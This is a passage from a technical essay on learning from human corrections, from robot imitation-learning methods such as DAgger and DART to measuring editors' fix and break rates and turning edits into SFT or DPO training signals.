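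Robotics researchers have compared labeling and takeovers in experiments with human participants. They didn't test edits or comments, so those two rows are based on reasoning about the work involved.

### People label badly what they cannot feel

The most direct evidence comes from *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016). Ten Berkeley students who knew robotics but not the learning methods taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster of four. Each gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller, then continued under two conditions, in an order that varied between students. In one, they gave 40 more demonstrations. The other was DAgger with the learner in full control. The robot made 40 attempts with its learned policy, and the student watched each on video at half speed and marked with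 a mouse how the robot should have moved.

Policies trained on demonstrations alone succeeded in about 60% of tests, compared with about 40% for policies trained partly on the mouse labels. DAgger's theory predicts the opposite, so either the labels were poor or the robot's own attempts led to situations that were harder to learn from.

To test the labels, Laskey and colleagues had five of the students steer the robot through five demonstrations each and then reproduce their own movements with the mouse. The correlation between the two was 0.60 for rotating the arm and 0.22 for extending it. Squared, these correlations mean that the labels captured about 36% of the variation in how the students rotated the arm and only 5% in how they extended it. The situations were the same for both sets of movements, so their difficulty can't explain the mismatch. Some of it may be due to the mouse, however,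 and a better interface might have captured more of what the students meant.

The evidence for harder situations is weaker. On held-out data, policies trained with labels missed the recorded arm movement by 3.4 mm on average, compared with 2.1 mm for policies trained with demonstrations. Laskey and colleagues call this difference significant, but the standard errors are 1.0 and 0.2 mm, so the gap is about 1.3 standard errors if we treat the two results as independent. Inconsistent labels would also raise the error of the policies trained with them, because the inconsistencies can't be predicted.

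In a simulated maze with a perfect corrector, the same team found that DAgger beat demonstrations when the learner was a simple linear model but only matched them when it was a deep decision tree. The two methods still performed alike when 30% of the labels were random, although both needed more data. The simulation made both kinds of data equally noisy, whereas with people the noise came from the labeling format and demonstrations were mostly free of it.

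Even accurate labels can mislead if they come from the wrong part of the task. Laskey and colleagues describe a race in which the road forks into a paved road and a muddy track. A learner that starts badly takes the track. The corrector objects once, at the fork, and then gives hundreds of sensible labels about how to drive through mud. The learner can match nearly all of these labels, and so have a low error rate, but still lose the race because it took the wrong road at the fork.

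The proof of this uses a task of three decisions and a learner that can follow only two rules, "always left" or "always right". The best first move is left, and the best moves after that are left on the left branch and right on the right branch. A quarter of the time, the corrector ends up on the right branch by chance, and the demonstration then consists of one "left" and two "rights". If the only initial demonstration is one of these, the learner adopts "always right", lands on the right branch every time, and keeps collecting the same three labels, so it never switches rules. The chance of this is 25% with one initial demonstration and 0.4% with four. Training on demonstrations alone eventually reaches the better rule, "always left".

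A language model can follow far subtler rules than "always left", so it should rarely get stuck for good. But the muddy track has a counterpart in text. An agent that edits the wrong file may need one label about the choice of file, and a diligent engineer may add thirty more about how to edit that file well. It is probably better to ask the corrector to label the earliest wrong decision and to spend little on labels for later decisions.

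### Letting the corrector take over

*HG-DAgger*, or human-gated DAgger (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), gives the person real control of the car. People steer badly when the car does not respond to them, a problem that Spencer and colleagues also describe. In the original DAgger, control switches at random from step to step, so the car responds to the driver at some moments and not at others. This feels like a delay in the steering, and people tend to react by steering harder. Pilots can set an aircraft swinging in the same way, by overcorrecting their own corrections.

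In HG-DAgger, the person watches the learner drive, takes the wheel when the situation looks unsafe, and keeps it until the car is safe again. Only these stretches enter the training data. Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a two-lane road with parked cars about every 30 meters. Every policy started from the same 10,000 labels, and each method then added five rounds of up to 2,000. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or behavior cloning. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, as the person's share of control fell from 85% to 44%. Kelly and colleagues suspect that an apparent delay in the car's response had begun to make the person's labels worse, but they did not measure label quality.

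Kelly and colleagues also trained policies on a real car with simulated obstacles. The behavior-cloning policy left the road six times and had one collision, the DAgger policy left the road once and had one collision, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. HG-DAgger clearly did better than behavior cloning, but its results were barely distinguishable from DAgger's, and they treat the result as a hint.

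A person correcting a coding agent won't feel any delay, but the lack of feedback is still a problem. An engineer who writes down the command the agent should have run at turn 30 never sees that command's output, whereas one who takes over from the agent does. A team that wants labels for single steps can restore some of this feedback by letting the engineer try each command in a copy of the agent's environment.

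The drawback of a long takeover is that the later states result from the human's actions rather than the learner's. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (Wang and Kantor, 2026) accepts long takeovers and repairs the data afterwards. It estimates how far the learner would stray from the recorded path, then generates extra training examples that start at that distance and lead back. In simulation, this worked better than adding the takeovers to the training data unchanged. However, a planning program stood in for the human, and it is hard to see how to compute a path from a flawed paragraph back to a good one.

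Another option is to disturb the demonstrator instead of running the learner. In *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017), the person demonstrates the task while the system adds small random errors to the controls, so every demonstration includes recoveries. To set the size of these errors, the system trains a policy on the first demonstrations, measures how far the policy's actions differ from the person's, and scales that difference up to allow for drift. In one experiment, four people taught a robot to reach a mustard bottle behind other groceries in a cupboard. Each gave 10 ordinary demonstrations and then 30 more under each condition. Policies succeeded 49% of the time without disturbances, 79% with moderate ones and 72% with stronger ones. The gain over ordinary demonstrations is large, even for a study of four people. The difference between 79% and 72% could easily be chance, but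 the researchers suggest that the stronger disturbances may have been too much for the demonstrators.

A text version would insert one of the model's typical mistakes into a half-finished session and ask the engineer to continue. The engineer would work normally and see the result of each action. Because the team would know where the mistake is, it could also check whether the engineer noticed it.

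### What silence means

When a person takes over once in 80 turns, most turns get no label. HG-DAgger discards these turns. Other methods treat them as approved, usually with a lower weight. But a person who doesn't take over may have approved of the turn, missed its fault, or noticed the fault and waited to see whether the agent would recover.

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the decision to step in. A person compares the value of the action they would take with the value they expect from the robot's next action. The person steps in when the gap is large enough to justify the effort:

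chance of stepping in = Φ(gap − c).

Here c is the burden of intervening, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and is one half when the gap equals c. The robot learns to copy the person's action when the person steps in, and otherwise learns that its own action was probably not much worse than the person's.

The effort of intervening, c, affects how much a team can learn from both corrections and silence. Suppose that 20% of an agent's turns are bad, with a gap of 2, and the rest are fine, with a gap of 0. With c = 1, the person steps in on 84% of the bad turns and 16% of the fine ones. Only 4.5% of the turns the person leaves alone are then bad, but 43% of the interventions are on fine turns. With c = 3, a busy reviewer steps in on 16% of the bad turns and almost none of the fine ones. Nearly every intervention is then justified, but 17% of the silent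 turns are bad, close to the original 20%. A team that makes intervening easy can therefore learn from silence but has to expect needless corrections. If intervening is laborious, the team should trust the corrections and ignore the silence.

Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the model with ten participants who watched a robot put an octagonal block through a matching hole and intervened 30–40% of the time. The model predicted their interventions better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds or a baseline that always guessed nobody would step in. In a separate test with one operator, the robot reached 80% success after four rounds of three attempts each, while methods that discarded the moments without intervention, or gave them a fixed weight, improved little.

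The formula accounts for approval and effort but handles the other causes of silence poorly. It covers only the current moment, so it cannot represent someone who waits for the robot to fail in a recoverable way, as Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge. It also assumes that the person knows what a good action is worth. If a reviewer shares the model's error about a library function, the reviewer sees no gap and the formula counts their silence as approval. One part of the problem is easier with text, because a reviewer can read the agent's command before it runs, whereas a robot's operator has to guess what the robot will do next.

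*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) addresses corrections that come too late. Its driving interface shows the person where the car will be over the next ten steps, about one second, if it keeps doing what it is doing, so the person can step in before the car reaches the danger. But a learner corrected early never receives labels for the dangerous states just ahead, so the method assumes that the person's action would also have been better than the learner's in the next few predicted states.

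Applying a person's action to more predicted states brings the training data closer to the states the learner actually reaches, but the action becomes a worse guide to the later ones. Four predicted states worked best in the driving simulator. With real people and 10,000 training steps, the method succeeded in 76% of tests and needed human control for 2,900 steps, while the best competing method succeeded in 46% and needed 4,900. With a neural network as the corrector, the success rate fell from 81% to 42% when training used the corrector's actions only in the states where it gave them. Applying those actions to predicted states therefore seems to account for much of the gain.

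Cai and colleagues assume that the corrector always knows the best action. If the corrector is wrong, their method copies the mistake into four more states. With a coding agent, a team can use the idea more safely by showing the engineer the earlier turns and asking where their advice began to apply. For example, "Stop reading and write a test" would have been good advice to the yamllint agent at turn 30, and probably at turn 15 too.

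### Letting the learner ask

Human-gated methods need someone to watch every output, which nobody can do for a model that produces thousands a day. The usual alternative is to have the learner request help when it is uncertain. A common measure of uncertainty is the disagreement among several networks trained on the same data. Kelly and colleagues recorded this disagreement whenever their driver took the wheel, and averaged the last quarter of the readings to get a threshold. A trained policy collided 12 times as often per meter when it started in states above the threshold as when it started below it. Disagreement predicted collisions fairly well, at least for this small driving task.

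With an unreliable corrector, the learner may be uncertain because it doesn't know what the corrector would say or because the corrector is undecided. Asking again helps mainly in the first case. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, give a rule that distinguishes the two. The learner estimates how likely the corrector is to give each answer. The *margin* is the most likely answer's lead over the second most likely. The learner also works out how far its estimate could be off, given all the answers so far, and asks only if an error that large could eliminate the margin.

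Suppose the learner estimates that the corrector would choose one command 70% of the time and another 30%. If each estimate could be off by up to 10 points, the first command is still more likely, so the learner doesn't need to ask. If each could be off by up to 25 points, the true figures could be 45% and 55%, making the second command more likely, so the learner asks.

The guarantees depend on three quantities. The first is the number of states in which the corrector is nearly undecided, counted only along the path that the corrector's most likely choices would produce. Keeping this number small is a mild requirement, because a human driver needs to be sure of what to do in normal driving, but not in every odd position a learner gets into. The second is how hard the corrector's answers are to predict in general. The third, which affects only the number of questions, is the *eluder dimension*,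 roughly the length of the longest series of situations in which the answers to the earlier ones may still not predict the answer to the next. Sekhari and colleagues prove that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable in the worst case. Nobody can compute the eluder dimension for a large language model, so the rule is more useful as a general guide than as an exact procedure.

They also prove a result that counts against takeovers. With two possible actions and a margin of one quarter, the corrector picks the better action 62.5% of the time. If a task takes 20 correct choices in a row, such a corrector completes it about once in 12,000 attempts, so its demonstrations almost never show the later steps. The same problem affects methods that let the corrector finish the learner's attempt. A learner that asks about one step at a time can follow the majority answer at each step and complete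 the task. People who can test and undo their work are much more reliable than this over a whole session, so the result matters mainly for tasks where mistakes can't be undone. The proof also assumes that the corrector's most likely answer is right, which is false when most people would make the same mistake.

In *ASKDAGGER* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025), a robot that asks for help shows the teacher its plan, such as which object it will pick up and where it will put it. The teacher can approve the plan, demonstrate a better one, or relabel it as the right response to a different instruction. For example, a robot that reaches for the pink block when told to take the purple one has produced a correct example of "take the pink block". In simulated sorting tasks, this approach reduced the number of demonstrations the teacher had to give, and the relabeled mistakes helped with objects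 that the instructions had never mentioned. Relabeling also suits code, because a function that solves the wrong problem is often a good solution to another.

Approving a plan takes less effort than writing one, but it also makes it easier for the corrector to accept a flawed plan that looks plausible. Luijkx and colleagues assume high-quality teachers, so their results don't show how often this would happen.

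Their method also addresses the main weakness of uncertainty gates, which is that a model can be confidently wrong. The user chooses a target, such as catching 90% of the learner's failures, and the system adjusts the threshold to meet it. It estimates how many failures it misses by sending some cases to the teacher at random, however confident the learner is. If it sends a fifth of all cases at random, the threshold has to catch only 87.5% of failures, because the random checks catch a fifth of the remaining 12.5%. Confident failures then get the highest priority in training. On a set of handwritten digits, the system stayed close to all nine targets it was tested on.

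### Wrong outputs or right ones

If a team can tell which outputs are wrong, for instance from failed tests, should it correct only those? In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, Apple researchers Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026) measured where a teacher model's advice is most useful, using small Qwen3 models as students. At points where a student's answer could continue in different ways, they had the student finish the answer many times after each possible next token and counted how often it ended up right. From these counts they worked out which change in the student's probabilities would raise its success rate fastest. They then compared that change with the one distillation would make, on a scale from 1 (the same direction) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite).

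The teacher has little to improve when the student is already heading toward a right answer. For the 0.6-billion-parameter student on BoolQ, a set of true-or-false reading questions, the average score was 0.044 on attempts that ended in a wrong answer and 0.011 on those that ended in a right one. Wrong attempts also scored higher for a larger student and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, although the difference could be chance in one of the four cases.

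The scores are also all close to zero, even on wrong answers. Many of the teacher's changes, such as writing "four" instead of "4", had no effect on success. How much the student and teacher disagreed barely predicted whether the advice would help. Human editors also have stylistic preferences, so it seems wise to ask them to change only what is wrong and to leave style for a separate pass.

*Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) seems to weaken the case for focusing corrections on wrong outputs. Distillation on problems that student and teacher both got wrong produced only slightly larger gains than distillation on problems that both solved. One teacher improved its student even when the teacher could solve none of the training problems, which suggests that the student was learning something other than correct answers, such as how to spread its probabilities over the possible next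 tokens. A human editor supplies no probabilities, so these results give no reason to expect that wrong human edits are harmless.

A simpler reason for human correctors to concentrate on wrong outputs is that editing a correct answer can break it but cannot make it more correct. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are wrong, and an editor repairs half of the wrong answers and breaks 5% of the right ones. Editing 100 random answers repairs 10 and breaks 4, a net gain of 6. If a filter can find a batch in which 60% are wrong, editing 100 of those repairs 30 and breaks 2, a net gain of 28. The filter will miss some kinds of errors, so the editor should still spend some time on answers chosen at random.

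### Edits and comments in language-model training

The best-known editing pipeline, described in Meta's 2024 report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, does nearly the opposite. Annotators compared two responses to a prompt and sometimes improved the one they preferred, either by editing it directly or by giving the model feedback and letting it revise its own response. This produced three responses in a fixed order, with the edited response ranked above the chosen one and the chosen one above the rejected one.

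Starting from the better response saves effort because less of it needs fixing, but it leaves the worse response uncorrected, and that response is likely to contain the model's most serious mistakes. Ranking each edited response above the original is also correct only if every edit is an improvement. If an annotator "corrects" a date that was right, the data ranks the wrong date above the right one. A low-effort safeguard is to show both versions to a second person, without saying which is the edit, and keep only the pairs where that person prefers the edit.

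NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset (2025) records people's written comments on model responses separately from edited responses that act on such comments. NVIDIA used the data to train one model to comment and another to edit. Separate records make errors easier to trace, since a reviewer can see whether the comment was mistaken or the edit failed to follow it. Comments also suit people who can recognize a fault but not fix it, such as a customer who knows that the summary of a phone call is wrong but could not write a better one in the company's format.

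## Measuring how often corrections are wrong

Before paying for thousands of corrections, a team needs to know how often correctors make mistakes and what kind they make. A single error rate is not enough, because very different correctors can have the same one. Suppose 900 of 1,000 outputs are right. A corrector who changes nothing leaves 100 wrong, and so does one who repairs 90 of the wrong outputs and breaks 90 of the right ones. Only the second would be valuable to a team that could identify the wrong outputs beforehand and send only those for correction.

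### Missed faults, bad repairs and new errors

Suppose the yamllint agent submits a patch and an engineer reviews it. If the patch is faulty, the engineer may miss the fault and approve it. The engineer may also notice the fault but repair it wrongly, for instance by making the code accept lists of patterns but no longer accept single strings. A partial repair might make lists work in the main settings but not in the settings for individual rules. If the agent's patch was right, the engineer may break it while tidying it up.

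Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, counted such outcomes for people who edited English-to-French machine translations of scientific abstracts about natural language processing (NLP). One group of editors consisted of NLP researchers, mostly working on their own abstracts, and the other of translators, linguists and translation students. The table covers the 24 texts that both groups edited.

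| | NLP researchers | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Faults in the machine translation | 353 | 358 |
| Repaired | 255 (72%) | 194 (54%) |
| Left alone | 68 (19%) | 131 (37%) |
| Changed, but still wrong | 30 (8%) | 33 (9%) |
| Correct passages changed harmlessly | 99 | 49 |
| Correct passages made wrong | 33 | 26 |

Most of the gap between the groups comes from noticing faults. The researchers changed 81% of the faulty passages and the translators 63%, but the researchers' changes to those passages were right 89% of the time and the translators' 85%. The translators may have left some faults alone deliberately. Translators learn to make only necessary edits, as Minder and colleagues point out, and some of the faults were too slight to carry any penalty.

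*The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) uses the same split for language models that revise their own answers. The fix rate is the chance that the model changes a wrong answer times the chance that the change repairs it, and the break rate is the chance that the model changes a right answer times the chance that the change makes it wrong. The split helps a team decide what to improve. If correctors overlook faults, they may need more time or more knowledge of the subject. If they find faults but repair them badly, someone else could write the repairs.

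When a question has only one right answer, any change to that answer makes it wrong, but an editor can change a correct passage of text and leave it correct. Of the correct passages that editors changed in Minder and colleagues' study, those changed by researchers became incorrect 25% of the time, and those changed by translators 35% of the time. The study did not count the correct passages that the editors left alone, so these figures are not break rates.

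The counts also do not separate partial repairs from failed ones, but a severity score can capture some of the difference. Minder and colleagues gave each minor error 1 penalty point, each major error 5 and each critical error 25. By that measure, the researchers' edits removed two thirds of the penalty and the translators' edits removed 42%. COMET, a widely used automatic measure of translation quality, rose by less than one point for either group on the full set of edited texts, so a team that relied on it would have concluded that editing achieved almost nothing.

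### When correction lowers accuracy

Let p be the share of outputs that are right before correction, f the fix rate and b the break rate. The corrector leaves a share 1 − b of the right outputs intact and repairs a share f of the wrong ones, so

accuracy afterwards = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)f.

Correction therefore helps only if (1 − p)f is greater than pb. If a model is right 60% of the time, a corrector with a fix rate of 70% and a break rate of 5% raises accuracy to 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.85, a gain of 25 percentage points. If the model is right 95% of the time, its remaining errors are probably harder to fix, so suppose the fix rate is 40% and the break rate is still 5%. Accuracy then falls to 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.9225, a loss of 2.75 points. The fix rate is still eight times the break rate, but the model has 19 times as many right answers as wrong ones.

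Gains and losses cancel when accuracy is f/(f + b), which is 93% for the first pair of rates and 89% for the second. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that repeated correction would converge to this accuracy if the rates stayed constant. In practice, the rates can change from round to round.

A model that rarely changes right answers to wrong ones can still lose accuracy by correcting itself if most of its answers were right to begin with. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave several models a set of school mathematics problems and then asked each problem again. GPT-4 Turbo corrected 23.9% of its wrong answers and changed only 3.2% of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. Llama 3 8B changed 8.3% of its right answers to wrong ones but corrected 44.9% of its wrong answers, and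 its accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1%.

Instructions also affect how often corrections are wrong. When Yang and colleagues told Llama 3 8B to look for errors, its fix rate rose slightly, to 47.9%, but its break rate jumped to 22.3%. At those rates, accuracy falls from 71.0% to 69.1%, whereas without the instruction it rose by seven points. People may react differently, but a team that tells its editors to "find the mistake" should check whether they start finding mistakes in correct answers.

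The rule classes every output as either right or wrong, so an edit that removes two of three faults counts for nothing, and a misplaced comma counts as much as a wrong drug dose. A team can account for unequal harm by weighting repairs by the harm they prevent and breaks by the harm they cause. In the 60% example, correction repairs 28 of every 100 answers and breaks 3, so it is no longer worthwhile if the average break causes more than about nine times the harm that the average repair prevents.

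Automatic scoring can also distort both rates. A program that searches a text for a final answer marks the text wrong if it can't find one. A revision that only adds the missing answer line then counts as a repair, and one that runs out of space before the answer counts as a break. Chen and colleagues separated these cases from real changes of answer. In five tests with two very large models, self-revision appeared to raise accuracy by as much as 27.5 points, but the net effect was exactly zero among answers that the program could read both before and after revision. A team that scores human edits by program should report format changes separately.

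### Slips and habits

Suppose two engineers each get 10% of their corrections wrong. The first makes random errors, which are occasional slips unrelated to the task. The second makes a systematic error, always misusing a certain library function that comes up in 10% of the tasks. The first engineer's corrections contain about nine good examples of any given thing for each bad one. The second engineer's corrections contain only bad examples of that function, so a model trained on them learns to misuse it too. Collecting more corrections from the same engineers helps only with the random errors.

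Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, expect hurried people and small models to make mostly systematic mistakes in complex writing tasks, because the mistakes come from faulty reasoning or social bias. This seems plausible, but the proportion of systematic mistakes surely varies with the task, so it is worth measuring.

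To measure how often corrections are wrong, a team can give the same output to the same corrector again some weeks later, and to several other correctors. A mistake that the corrector doesn't repeat was probably a slip. If the corrector repeats it and the others avoid it, it is a personal habit. If most of the correctors make it, it is a shared error, which is the hardest kind to discover from the corrections alone.

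The team should also report fix rates by type of fault. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), AI reviewers looked for bugs planted in short Python functions. Some of the functions broke a professional convention that reviewers could not learn from the code, such as the rule for calculating part of a year's insurance premium. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model. An average would hide this variation. It would also hide that review removes the obvious bugs, so the faults left in "checked" programs are nearly all of the kind that reviewers can't detect.

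### Planting outputs with known answers

The most direct way to estimate f and b is to mix outputs with known answers into the corrector's ordinary work:

1. Collect wrong outputs and right ones, and confirm which is which by tests or a careful expert check.
2. Mix them with ordinary outputs so that the corrector can't recognize them.
3. Have someone who hasn't seen the originals' status judge the corrected versions.
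4. Calculate f from the wrong outputs and b from the right ones, for each corrector and each type of fault.

If a team tests editors only on outputs that contain errors, an editor who rewrites everything can look excellent. Teams are often tempted to leave out correct outputs because they contain no errors to find.

The wrong outputs should contain the kinds of mistakes the model makes, and these are hard to imitate. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to hide bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. These bugs were more severe on average than the model's own and harder for people to find. The team's other test set used natural bugs that were too easy to find, because a person had already caught them. Tests with inserted bugs will therefore tend to underestimate correctors, while tests with previously caught bugs will tend to overestimate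 them. One way to avoid both biases is to use the model's own failures on tasks with automatic tests, and hide the tests from the corrector.

Planting more outputs makes the estimates of the fix rate and break rate more precise. If the corrector for the earlier model that is right 95% of the time repairs 80 of 200 planted wrong outputs (40%) and breaks 20 of 400 planted right ones (5%), the formula used for the coding agents' success rates gives standard errors of 3.5 percentage points for the fix rate and 1.1 for the break rate. The 95% confidence interval for the break rate then runs from 2.9% to 7.1%.

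The change in accuracy is 0.05f − 0.95b, so its standard error is the square root of (0.05 × 3.5)² + (0.95 × 1.1)², or about 1.05 points. The estimated loss is 2.75 points, with an interval from 0.7 to 4.8, so the team can be fairly confident that this corrector lowers accuracy. If it had planted only 100 right outputs and seen 5 of them broken, the interval would run from a loss of 6.8 points to a gain of 1.3. Using 50 wrong outputs instead of 200 would barely widen the original interval. When a model is already accurate, a team should test the corrector mostly on right outputs.

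If a corrector breaks none of 100 right outputs, the true break rate could still be as high as about 3%. With a fix rate of 40% and a starting accuracy of 95%, correction only helps if the break rate is below 2.1%, so even this perfect record wouldn't show that it helps. These calculations also treat the outputs as independent. If four people do all the correcting, the interval applies to those four and may be far too narrow for the next four the team hires.

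### Why agreement does not establish correctness

Planted outputs cover only the mistakes that somebody thought to plant. To find others, a team can have a second person correct the same original without seeing the first correction. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) reports that people who review marked-up translations change their own earlier annotations least, other people's more and a machine's most, so the same person should not do both corrections. Much of the benefit of a second pass seems to come from finding errors that the first one missed.

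OpenAI found such errors in its own training data in 2024. McAleese and colleagues took ChatGPT training examples that a human rater had called "flawless" and used a model to look for faults in them. When the model flagged an example, people reviewed it with the model's criticism in view. They found a problem that substantially lowered the rating in 24% of these cases. In a separate test, second raters who didn't see any model criticism gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" examples. The 24% covers only examples that the model had flagged, so it is not an error rate for the whole dataset, and the criticism may have swayed some reviewers. Still, the results suggest that unaided second raters can overlook many of the same faults as the first.

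Mathematics shows how misleading agreement can be. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, had 13 judges, all with experience of the International Mathematical Olympiad or the last stages of selection for it, mark more than 5,000 AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect. Two judges marked about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge errs independently with probability e, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

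0.904 = (1 − e)² + e².

This gives an error rate of 5%, which the researchers call low. Suppose instead that 10% of the proofs contain a trap that fools every judge, and that the judges err independently on the rest. If their error rate on the rest is 5.7%, they still agree on 90.4% of all proofs, but each judge is wrong on 15% of them, so the agreement rate can't distinguish this case from the first.

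An expert check of a random sample can reveal mistakes the judges share, provided that the sample includes cases where they agreed. If the judges' errors were independent, fewer than one in 100 agreed verdicts would be wrong, but with the traps, about 11 in 100 would be. Many projects check only the disagreements. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) had two experts grade 48 solutions separately and then discuss those on which they differed. This settles the differences but can't reveal a mistake that both experts made. The expert who checks the agreed cases also needs some advantage over the original correctors, such as more time or the ability to run the code, or the check may repeat their mistakes.

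Graders who see the same AI feedback can make the same errors. Dekoninck and colleagues showed their judges a list of possible problems that a model had found in each proof. To test whether the lists biased the judges, they compared the judges' agreement with that model before and after introducing the lists, and found no significant difference. Graders in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) could also consult an AI's judgment, and two experts independently graded more than 40% of the solutions. If both experts saw the same AI comment, their grades were not fully independent.

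A related mistake is to assume that human edits are always right. *LangMark* (2025), a collection of about 207,000 human edits of machine translations, scores AI editors by whether they change the same segments as the human did. If the human missed an error, an AI that fixes it loses points as though the edit were unnecessary. Such a dataset can be used to measure how closely models imitate people, but not how often people are wrong.

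### Estimating error rates without an answer key

When three or more correctors judge some of the same outputs, comparing their judgments can show who is less reliable, even if nobody knows the right answers. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979. It starts with a guess at each true answer, such as the majority judgment, and uses those guesses to estimate each person's error rates. It then revises the guesses, giving more weight to people who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. The method estimates separately how often each person misses faults and how often they object to correct outputs.

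A simplified case shows why this works. Suppose three reviewers judge whether outputs need correction, and each errs equally often on right and wrong outputs, independently of the others. If a reviewer's error rate is e, their skill is defined as 1 − 2e, so a perfect reviewer has a skill of 1 and one who tosses a coin has a skill of 0. For any two reviewers, twice their agreement rate minus 1 equals the product of their skills.

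Suppose Ana and Ben agree on 86% of outputs, Ana and Carla on 77%, and Ben and Carla on 74%. The products of their skills are then 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. Ana's skill squared is 0.72 × 0.54/0.48 = 0.81, so her skill is 0.9 and her error rate is 5%. Dividing 0.72 and 0.54 by 0.9 gives skills of 0.8 for Ben and 0.6 for Carla, so their error rates are 10% and 20%.

The calculation fails if the reviewers share mistakes. Suppose the true error rates stay the same, but Ben and Carla learned the job from the same faulty manual and often make the same mistakes, so they now agree on 84% of outputs. Their agreement with Ana doesn't change, but the formula now puts Ana's error rate at 12% and Ben's at 2%. Ana, the best reviewer, looks much worse than Ben, who is wrong twice as often, because the method treats Ben and Carla's agreement as evidence that they are right. More sophisticated versions can model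 some of these dependencies, but a modest number of planted outputs is a simpler safeguard.

The method also works only when verdicts can match exactly. Two good rewrites of a paragraph rarely match, so a team has to reduce each one to an answer to a question such as "Did this output need correction?" before applying the method.

### How often people miss faults

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, asked 29 developers to review short programs in which the researchers had planted 48 problems, ranging from duplicated code to logical errors. The developers had a median of ten years' programming experience, and the programs needed no specialist knowledge. In the median review, the developers found half of the planted problems.

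Giving reviewers a ChatGPT review to start from did not raise that figure. The AI's reviews identified 42% of the planted problems on average, and the developers kept 89% of its comments but added little. They also concentrated on the places it had flagged, commenting on 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for reviewers working alone. When a team collects second opinions, a common starting point can therefore make reviewers agree more without making them more accurate. The experiment used GPT-4, and current models would find more of the problems, but reviewers could still neglect whatever the model misses.

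For mathematics, Dekoninck and colleagues' 5% is an average over correct and incorrect proofs. Most disagreements between their judges arose because one judge overlooked an error. About 57% of the proofs in the collection are incorrect, so if all the disagreements arose this way, the same agreement rate implies that a judge passes about 9% of incorrect proofs, again assuming independence. These judges were unusually well qualified, so this rate is probably close to the best a team can expect from quick human checks of difficult proofs.

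Professional translators miss even blatant errors. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) planted 13 critical errors, such as reversed statements and altered numbers, in texts that 24 translators then edited. Translators who were shown highlights on suspicious passages corrected 16–20% more of these errors than those who were not. Yet most of them said the highlights hadn't helped them find anything they would otherwise have missed, so correctors' opinions are evidently a poor guide to what improves their work.

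Sarti and colleagues also found large differences in how much people edit. Without highlights, translators into Italian changed about 5% of the text and translators into Dutch about 14%. Highlights raised the Italian figure to 12–16% but lowered the Dutch one to 9–11%. With only three translators per language in each condition, personal habits may explain much of this. An editor who changes three times as much text has more chances to fix errors and to introduce new ones, so one editor's rates may not apply to another.

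Evidence on factual checking comes mainly from medicine. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, physicians edited notes that a model had drafted. An audit of 50 drafts found one fabrication, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, but the least experienced one left it in. One error and six people are far too few to estimate a fix rate. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in clinics, cites evidence that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions are especially hard to notice, because the reviewer has to recognize that something is absent. The same is true of a model's summary, where an editor who only checks each sentence against the source won't find missing facts.

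Break rates are much harder to find than fix rates. Tufano and colleagues measured how many planted problems reviewers found, and Sarti and colleagues' planted errors also test only detection. Minder and colleagues counted newly introduced errors, but not how many passages were correct to begin with. Yet whether editing helps a good model depends on the break rate. With the researchers' fix rate of 72% and a model that is right 95% of the time, editing helps only if the editor breaks fewer than 3.8% of right answers. With the translators' fix rate of 54%, the limit is 2.8%. A team can't learn from published figures whether its own editors stay below that limit, so it has to plant right answers and count how many the editors make wrong.

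## Turning a correction into a training signal

Suppose a model summarizes a phone call as "The customer wants a refund by Tuesday", and an editor changes "Tuesday" to "Thursday". A team that knows roughly how often its editors are wrong still has to decide how to train on this edit. It can treat the new sentence as an example to copy. It can assume only that the new sentence is better than the old one. Or it can use the size of the change, one word in seven, to measure how bad the old sentence was.

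### Three readings of one edit

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) gives a training method for each reading. Let x be the context, y the model's output, y′ the edited version, π the policy being trained and π₀ the model before training.

To imitate the edit, the team applies SFT to the edited text, which means minimizing

−log π(y′ | x).

To use the edit as a preference, the team trains the model to favor y′ over y. The common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimizes

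−log σ(β log [π(y′ | x)/π₀(y′ | x)] − β log [π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)]),

where σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and is one half at zero. The loss falls when training raises the probability of the edited version by a larger factor than that of the original. The constant β controls how closely the new policy stays to π₀.

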